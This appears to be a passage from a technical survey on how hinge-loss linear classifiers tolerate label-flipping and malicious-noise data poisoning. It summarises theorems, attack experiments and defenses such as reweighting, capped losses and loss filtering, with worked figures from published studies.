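The table applies the theorem with d = 10,000, M = 0.02 and ρ = 1/2, ignoring constants and logarithms in S(O).

| Adversary | S(O) | Condition | Tolerated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces examples | ηn | 0.01(1 − η) > 2η | 0.5% |
| Flips labels | ηn/√d = 0.01ηn | 0.01(1 − η) > 0.02η | 33% |

Every flipped point lies at least 0.02 from the true boundary, so S(O) is at least 0.02ηn, which lowers the tolerated share from 33% to at most 20%.

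The logarithms matter more for accuracy. At M = 0.02, the slab's half-width is at most 0.01, which is one standard deviation. If the two classes are Gaussian with centres at opposite points, about 35% of examples have less than half of the clean data within one standard deviation, so the theorem guarantees only 65% accuracy. To guarantee 99% with ρ = 1/2, the half-width must be about 2.6 standard deviations, so the margin must be at least 0.052.

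### The theorem for log-concave classes

Talwar's main corollary assumes that the margin is at least a constant times log(d)/√d, and that each class is a mixture of a fixed number of isotropic log-concave parts whose centres lie within a constant times M of the origin. Under these assumptions, the hinge minimiser trained on a sample of order d has an error of only 1/poly(d) on clean data, even if an adversary flips some constant fraction of the training labels. The theorem doesn't specify this fraction. For a target error β, the margin must be of order log(1/β)/√d.

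This is only slightly more than random data provides. With Gaussian features scaled to length about 1, most points already lie at a distance of order 1/√d from any boundary through the centre, a margin Talwar calls trivial. But the few points closer than that are the ones a slightly tilted boundary misclassifies, so if there is a gap around the true boundary, a small tilt causes no errors.

### Which condition the worst-case data sets break

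On the original four points, with 1% of labels false and M = 0.005, the slabs are as dense as they can be because every clean example has the same signed position, apart from the constant coordinate. But the data fails the second condition because the false examples pull harder than the clean ones. At M = 0.05 the clean pull is ten times as large, and the hinge loss succeeds, as the theorem predicts.

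In the three groups that Ben-David and colleagues use for their lower bound, the minority's pull is too small and S(O) is too large. At M = 0.1, the minority has 50 examples, and there are ten false examples at distance 1. For the classifier that labels everything positive, the minority's slab contains only the minority, so its pull is 50 × 0.1 = 5, while S(O) is about 10. If the ten false examples pointed in ten perpendicular directions, S(O) would be only about 3.3, and the minority's pull would be large enough for the proof to work.

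Long and Servedio's three points fail even with random flips. At M = 0.05 with 10% of labels flipped, the clean penalisers pull with 450 × 0.05 = 22.5, but S(O) is about 29, mostly from flipped copies of the single point at distance 1. Talwar's corollary excludes such data by requiring the centres to lie within a constant times M of the origin. Having many features is not enough, because in any dimension an adversary can flip a tight cluster far from the origin, whose examples all pull in the same direction.

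### Reweighting examples that an adversary may have replaced

Talwar's rate for malicious noise is of order M because replaced examples can all point the same way. Shen gets a constant rate by giving such examples less weight before minimising the hinge loss. The clean points must come from an equal mixture of at most 64 log-concave parts, each with variance at most 1/d in every direction and its centre within 2M of the origin. For a target error ε, the margin must be at least 16 ln(2/ε)/√d. The algorithm has three steps:

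1. Discard examples that lie unusually far from the origin.
2. Give each remaining example a weight between 0 and 1. The total weight must stay close to the number of examples, and the weighted average of (u·x)² must stay below a fixed limit for every unit vector u.
3. Minimise the weighted hinge loss over weight vectors of length at most 1/M.

Suppose d = 10,000 and the adversary puts 1% of the examples at one unit vector. These examples add 0.01 to the average squared component in that direction, while clean Gaussian features add about 0.0001. If the limit is 0.001, the second step has to cut the average weight of the replaced examples to about 9% of its original value, which reduces their pull by the same factor.

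A cleverer adversary places the examples less conspicuously, but Shen shows that their total pull is then at most of order n√(η/d). The clean neighbours' pull is of order ρMn, and M is at least of order 1/√d, so the dimension cancels when the two pulls are compared, and a constant η is tolerable.

Shen's theorem covers noise rates only up to 2⁻³², or about one example in four billion. With only two parts in the mixture, the same calculation gives a limit of about one in 260,000. Talwar's unweighted analysis gives a far higher limit of 0.5% at d = 10,000, so Shen's result matters for how the rate scales with dimension. The required margin is also large. For an error of 1%, it is 0.85 at d = 10,000 and falls to 0.1 only with about 720,000 features.

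Zeng and Shen (2025), in *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, adapt the method to classifiers that use only s of the d features. They limit the sum of the absolute weights to √s, which reduces the sample size from roughly d to about s² log⁵ d. Their result allows a noise rate of at most 2⁻²⁸, and they say that better constants would allow 2⁻⁹/k² for k parts, or about 0.05% for two. They note that a simpler version of the algorithm handles a constant rate of flipped labels.

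### What limits the reweighting method

Shen expected that a different algorithm could remove the logarithm from the margin. *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning* (Li, 2026) shows that the current approach can't remove it in polynomial time. This approach uses a few moments of the data, meaning averages of powers such as the variance, to infer that slabs are dense. Li proves that any such method needs either a margin of order √log(1/ε)/√d or moments up to an order that grows like log(1/ε), and using those higher moments makes the running time grow faster than any polynomial. For a fixed margin, Shen's guarantee therefore can't go below an error of about e^(−cM√d), for some constant c. The barrier doesn't apply to iterative methods such as localisation.

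Li also explains why Shen's bound contains √η. If the clean data has small clusters at distance σ/√η, where σ² is the variance limit, an adversary can hide a share η of false examples among them. These examples add exactly σ² to the average square, so they stay within the limit, and their total pull is √η × σn. A method that looks only at variances and ignores labels can't tell them from the clean points. Limiting the moment of order 2t improves √η to η^(1 − 1/(2t)), but the tolerated share never exceeds a quarter of the slab density.

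Li also shows why the number of parts matters. If one part of the mixture contains only about a fraction η of the data, an adversary can supply equally many copies of it with the opposite label. No learner can then tell which labels are true, so every learner's error is at least η/(2(1 − η)), or about 0.5% at η = 1%. At that noise rate, the attack requires a mixture with at least 99 equal parts, so it doesn't contradict Shen's theorem, which allows at most 64.

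### More than two classes

*Efficient and Noise-Tolerant PAC Learning of Multiclass Linear Classifiers* (Adhikari and Zeng, 2026) extends the approach to k classes. The classifier has one weight vector per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The paper allows nasty noise, in which the adversary sees the whole clean sample and then replaces up to a fraction η of it. This is harder to handle than malicious noise because the adversary can also choose which clean examples to remove.

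The algorithm does most of its cleaning before it minimises any loss:

1. Group the points into clusters, ignoring the labels, with a method that tolerates corrupted points.
2. Find the most common label in each cluster and delete the examples with any other label.
3. Minimise a multiclass hinge loss, which asks the correct class to outscore every other class by a fixed amount, on the remaining examples.

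If the adversary only flips labels, the clusters are right, and true labels are the majority in each cluster, the second step deletes every false label. The classifier is then trained on clean data by minimising the hinge loss. Much of the robustness to flipped labels therefore comes from the clustering, which relies on the clusters being well separated.

The theorem tolerates noise rates up to 1/(4,096k²), which is about 0.006% for two classes and 0.00024% for ten. A margin of order σ√(k/ε) is enough if each part of the mixture has a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction. If the parts are also log-concave, a margin of order σ log(k/ε) is enough. With two classes and an error of 1%, the explicit constants require margins of at least 113σ and 50σ respectively. Each part must also contain a share of the data close to 1/k. Adhikari and Zeng attribute the k² in the noise rate to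 the same square-root loss as in Shen's method, and leave open whether a rate of order 1/k is possible.

### How close real data come

In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured related quantities on real data. They trained a linear support vector machine on clean data and compared the distance between the class means along its weight vector with both the spread within each class and the width of the region where an attacker may place points. The last column shows how much the best known attack raised the test error by adding 3% of crafted examples, which is a stronger attack than flipping labels.

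| Data set | Class distance in standard deviations | Class distance/width of allowed region | Clean test error | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits 6 and 9 | 6.9 | 0.24 | 0.3% | 2.7 points |
| Handwritten digits 1 and 7 | 6.3 | 0.23 | 1.2% | 2.4 points |
| Adult (census incomes) | 9.7 | 0.33 | 21.5% | 3.2 points |
| Dogfish (photos of dogs and fish) | 5.1 | 0.05 | 0.8% | 7.9 points |
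| Handwritten digits 4 and 9 | 4.4 | 0.14 | 4.3% | 6.6 points |
| Enron (spam filtering) | 1.2 | 0.01 | 2.9% | 31.9 points |

The figures for Adult look better than they should, because Suya and colleagues left out test points that the clean classifier gets wrong.

None of these data sets clearly meets Talwar's conditions. For two Gaussian classes, a guarantee of 99% accuracy with ρ = 1/2 requires a margin of about 5.2 standard deviations. For 99% of the points to clear that margin, the class means must be about 15 standard deviations apart. A lower density requires less separation but also reduces the tolerated corruption. The digits 6 and 9 withstand the attack reasonably well at less than half that distance, so the conditions are stricter than necessary. Still, the most vulnerable data set has by far the smallest class distance on both measures, as the theory would suggest, though with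 so few data sets this is only a correlation.

A low clean error doesn't imply a useful margin. Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of Enron emails closest to the boundary, which lowered the clean error to 0.2%, but the attack still raised the error by 33 points. On the full Enron data, discarding outliers raised the second ratio from 0.01 to 0.11 but lowered the error after the attack only from 34.8% to 28.8%. The distance between the classes stayed at 1.2 standard deviations, and reweighting can't change that distance either.

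Spam may also violate the assumption that no small group of examples points in its own direction. Spammers often send many nearly identical emails, which form a tight cluster. If bots vote "not spam" on all of them, the false labels all push the classifier in the same direction.

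## Experiments with flipped labels on real data

Even an adversary who can flip labels but not add crafted examples can make a support vector machine no better than guessing if the training set is small and a large share of its labels is flipped. Random flips do much less harm.

### Random flips and chosen flips

In *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, one of the first studies of this problem, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) showed that an adversary who controls some of the training data can subvert a support vector machine. They proposed defending against this with a simple correction to the kernel matrix, which records how similar the training examples are to each other.

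In *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (2012), Xiao, Xiao and Eckert compared four ways of choosing which training labels to flip: at random, nearest the boundary first, farthest from the boundary first, and with an optimisation method that searches for a damaging combination. They used ten standard data sets. They trained each machine with the hinge loss on 200 examples, flipping up to 60 of the labels (30%), and tested it on 800 others, half from each class, so random guessing has an error of 50%.

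Random flips sometimes had little effect, while the optimised flips and the farthest-first flips raised the error significantly. The optimised flips raised it most when only a few labels were flipped. With a Gaussian kernel, flipping 10% of the labels this way brought the error to 50% on many of the data sets. Linear classifiers needed more flips to reach 50%, but the share needed stayed roughly constant as the training set grew.

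On two-dimensional synthetic data, the nearest-first flips did the least harm, as the theory suggests. The optimised flips did more harm than the farthest-first ones. One reason is probably that the farthest points may partly cancel each other's effect on the classifier.

In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2022, first appeared in 2015), Xiao, Biggio and colleagues repeated the comparison with stronger attacks. They used five data sets with 500 training examples each and chose the regularisation strength by cross-validation. When they flipped 20% of the labels, their four optimised attacks raised the test error to almost 50%, while random, nearest-first and farthest-first flips barely raised it to 30%. The results were broadly similar for linear classifiers and Gaussian kernels, except that farthest-first flips worked rather well against the linear classifiers.

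In both studies the attacker knows the whole training set and the learning method, which few real attackers do. But the attacks are heuristics, so the worst possible flips could do more damage. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tried to find the worst 20 flips among 300 labels by checking every combination, and gave up after a month.

### An upper limit on the damage

An attack that fails doesn't show that a data set is safe, because a better attack may exist. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) therefore gives approximate upper limits on the loss under any attack of a given size. In its setting, the attacker adds examples instead of flipping labels, and the defender discards any point outside an allowed region before training.

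The argument resembles the proof of the (B + 1)ν bound. Suppose the attacker adds εn examples to n clean ones, and h minimises the total hinge loss. For any other linear classifier g,

clean loss of h ≤ clean loss of g + ε × (largest loss of g on any allowed point).

Here "clean loss" means the average hinge loss on the n clean examples. If g has margin M on the clean data and its scores lie in [−B, B], the right-hand side is at most (B + 1)ε. But real data rarely have such a margin, so it is better to choose the g that minimises the right-hand side. This is a convex problem, and its solution limits the damage from every allowed attack. Steinhardt and colleagues extend this limit to the test error by assuming that the training set is large enough for training and test losses to agree, and that discarding some clean outliers hardly changes the classifier.

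The limits varied greatly between data sets. Images of the digits 1 and 7 and photos of dogs and fish were resilient to attack even with a simple defence. On IMDB film reviews, an attack that added 3% of false examples raised the test error from 12% to 23%.

### Changing a single prediction

An attacker may care about only one prediction, such as the decision on their own loan application. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) studied the smallest number of training labels such an attacker must change so that some linear classifier fits all the labels after the changes and also gives the targeted case the label the attacker wants. They prove that finding this number exactly is NP-complete, so they compute upper and lower bounds for it.

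The next table gives the average upper limit for seven of their 15 data sets with the hinge loss. The last column shows how often the target received the wanted label after retraining on the changed labels.

| Data set | Training examples | Labels changed | Share | Wanted label after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits 0 and 4 | 1,404 | 11 | 0.8% | 17% |
| Letters D and O | 1,335 | 38 | 2.9% | 55% |
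| Census incomes | 80,136 | 2,542 | 3.2% | 33% |
| Essay scores (word features) | 11,678 | 496 | 4.2% | 21% |
| Pullovers and shirts | 10,800 | 1,390 | 12.9% | 98% |
| Tweets (word features) | 18,000 | 4,256 | 23.6% | 100% |
| Film reviews (word features) | 6,920 | 1,758 | 25.4% | 99% |

For one image of a 0, changing two of the 1,404 labels was enough for some linear classifier to fit the data and classify the image as a 4. But success rates are low where few labels were changed. The changes guarantee only that such a classifier exists, and training may instead find one that fits the labels about as well but leaves the target's classification unchanged. On the census data, flipping extra labels at random, up to four times the original number, sharply lowered overall accuracy without making success more likely.

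The large counts are also hard to interpret because they include the labels that a linear classifier would get wrong anyway, since the classifier must fit every label after the changes. Those labels probably make up most of the total for the tweets and film reviews. IP-Relabel, an older method that uses the victim's loss function and doesn't require a perfect fit, changed an average of 67 labels in the film reviews and 216 in the tweets, or about 1% of each. After retraining, the target received the label the attacker wanted 61% of the time for the film reviews and 54% for the tweets. So changing about 1% of the labels can be enough to change a chosen prediction, at least for an attacker who knows how the victim trains.

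The lower limits are mostly too weak to reassure a defender. They average 0.03 labels for the handwritten digits and 87 for the census data, where the median is zero. Gupta and colleagues also cleaned the training labels first by comparing each example with its nearest neighbours. This raised the average number of changes needed on only two of the 15 data sets and lowered it on the rest.

### Capping the loss

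One remedy is to cap the loss. The ramp loss, for example, is the hinge loss capped at a fixed maximum. *Robust and sparse support vector machine via hybrid truncated loss* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the ramp loss with the hinge loss, the squared loss, a loss that equals 1 for every signed score below 1, and the paper's own hybrid truncated loss. The hybrid loss is zero for signed scores of at least 1, rises as the score falls below 1, and equals 1 for every misclassified example, however far it lies from the boundary.

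The experiments used a data set of 683 breast cancer cases and one of 690 Australian credit applications, with up to 10% of the labels in each class flipped at random. The table gives the average accuracy over five folds. The "predicted" columns show the accuracy we would expect if the flips also affected the test labels but did not harm the classifier.

| Loss | Cancer, no flips | Cancer, 10% flipped | Predicted | Credit, no flips | Credit, 10% flipped | Predicted |
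|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 96.9% | 87.3% | 87.5% | 85.5% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Squared | 96.1% | 87.3% | 86.8% | 86.1% | 78.6% | 78.9% |
| Ramp | 96.4% | 87.9% | 87.1% | 85.5% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Counting | 97.1% | 88.0% | 87.7% | 85.8% | 77.7% | 78.6% |
| Hybrid truncated | 97.2% | 88.3% | 87.8% | 86.1% | 78.8% | 78.9% |

Flipping 10% of the labels at random lowered the hinge loss's measured accuracy on the cancer data by almost ten percentage points. Yang and colleagues don't say that they kept the test labels clean. If they flipped those too, a classifier with true accuracy a would score 0.8a + 0.1 even if the flips had not affected training. Every measured accuracy is within one point of this prediction. The most likely explanation is that the flips hardly damaged any of the classifiers, including those trained with the hinge and squared losses.

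The experiment gives little evidence on whether capping helps. At 10% flips, the hybrid loss beats the hinge loss by 1.0 point on the cancer data and 0.3 on the credit data, while the ramp loss beats it by 0.6 points on the cancer data and only matches it on the credit data. Without flips, the hybrid loss leads the hinge loss by 0.3 points on the cancer data and 0.6 on the credit data. These differences are small compared with the standard deviation between folds, which is about one point for the cancer data and two to three for the credit data. The counting loss does worse than the hinge loss on the credit data once labels are flipped.

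Capping should help most against chosen flips far from the boundary, which Yang and colleagues didn't test.

The cost of giving up convexity depends heavily on the solver. On ten larger data sets with no added flips, the averages were:

| Loss | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 88.7% | 22 seconds |
| Ramp | 88.4% | 629 seconds |
| Counting | 88.8% | 3.2 seconds |
| Hybrid truncated | 88.9% | 2.7 seconds |

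The solver for the ramp loss replaces the non-convex problem with a series of convex ones, which is slow. The solver for the hybrid loss works on a small, changing subset of the examples. Training was faster with the hybrid loss than with the hinge loss partly because Yang and colleagues used a general-purpose kernel solver for the hinge loss, and much faster solvers exist for linear classifiers. The ten data sets also come from only two sources, with seven sampled from the same census data and three from the same web-page data.

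The main theoretical drawback remains even with a fast solver. Yang and colleagues prove that their method converges to a point that satisfies local optimality conditions, but this point may not give the best classifier. On the original four points with M = 0.005, the reversed classifier with w = −1 is a local minimum of the hybrid loss, as it is of the capped hinge loss.

### Discarding high-loss examples

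Another remedy keeps the convex loss but ignores the examples on which it is currently largest. *Quantile-based Loss Filtering for Outlier-Robust Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Haddock, Ma and Rebrova, 2026) studies a simple version. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent updates the weights using one random example at a time. The filtered method draws k examples, computes the loss on each, keeps the fraction q with the lowest losses, and picks one of those at random for the update. It never discards an example permanently, so a correctly labelled example that the classifier gets wrong early on can still be used later.

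Their tests with flipped labels use only synthetic data, with 200 points in two round Gaussian clusters. They measure the loss on the correctly labelled examples and how far the learned weights are from those learned on clean data, but give no accuracy figures.

With the hinge loss and 5% of labels flipped, the filter clearly outperformed ordinary training on both measures, but the two boundaries looked almost the same. The difference in predictions was easier to see with the logistic loss. When 10% of the labels were flipped, all of them from one class, ordinary training misclassified some correctly labelled examples of that class, while the filtered classifier got every correctly labelled example right.

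The best value of q was usually close to the share of correct labels, which a user rarely knows. Setting q too high includes false labels in training, while setting it too low leaves correct examples unused. With the lowest q, which always chooses the example with the lowest loss, training made almost no progress when k was large, because the classifier already fits that example and has little to learn from it. With the logistic loss, setting q too low was safer than setting it slightly too high.

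The filter also needs k loss evaluations for each update. In the main experiments k was 200, the size of the whole data set, although smaller samples also worked.

The convergence theorem for large samples doesn't cover these classification tests. It assumes that a single weight vector minimises the loss on every correct example, which isn't true for the regularised logistic or hinge loss. It also requires the number of false labels to be smaller than both qk and (1 − q)k. If q equals the share of correct labels, (1 − q)k can't exceed the number of false labels even when k is the size of the whole data set, so the best values of q in the experiments lie at or near the limit of what the theorem allows.

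Filtering by loss relies on false labels having larger losses than true ones, which depends on where training starts. Consider the four points again, with M = 0.005, 1% false labels, no offset and q = 0.99. Suppose the filter looks at all the examples and training takes small steps:

- **If w starts out clearly positive,** the false examples have the largest losses. The filter removes exactly those, and training finds the correct classifier.
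- **If w starts out clearly negative,** the true examples have the largest losses. They all have the same loss and make up 99% of the data, so the filter keeps everything, and training ends near the reversed classifier as it would without a filter.

An attack that has already skewed the classifier can therefore get past the filter. Retraining from the weights of an older, clean classifier would help in this example, but not if the attacker had influenced the older classifier too.

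### Comparing the damage with the worst-case bound

None of these studies measures the margin, so we can't calculate (B + 1)ν for any of their data sets. We can still check which results are consistent with the bound, because it is at least 2ν. All points lie in the unit ball, so B is at least 1 for any two-class data with a margin.

With 20% of labels flipped, as in the experiments by Xiao and colleagues, and ν about 20%, the bound is at least 40% and exceeds 100% for any margin below 0.25, so a test error of almost 50% is compatible with nearly any margin. The experiments show that chosen flips can do great damage, but they don't test how the damage depends on B.

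The random flips in the cancer data allow a slightly better comparison with the bound. If the test labels were flipped too, the hinge classifier disagreed with 12.7% of the given labels when 10% were false. The bound would allow at least 20%, and much more when the margin is small. The damage was well below the worst case, as we would expect when the flips are random and the data aren't built to make them harmful.

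Small training sets cause another problem. Each example in gisette, one of the ten data sets used by Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, has 5,000 features, so a linear classifier trained on only 200 examples can usually fit any set of labels, including the false ones. The training error can then be zero while the error on new examples is large, and the (B + 1)ν bound applies only to the training error. The version for new data adds a term of order B²/n, which is already around 1 when n = 200 and the margin is 0.07.

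The counts from Gupta and colleagues don't test the bound either, because the bound limits the overall error rate. A classifier can get 99.9% of examples right and still misclassify the one the attacker chose.

A useful test would flip at most 1% of the labels in a large data set, scale the points to fit in the unit ball, and report how many examples the best known linear classifier fails to classify correctly at each margin. Researchers who don't report these margin results could still report the trained classifier's average hinge loss on the flipped training set, which is an upper bound on its training error and takes almost no extra work to compute.
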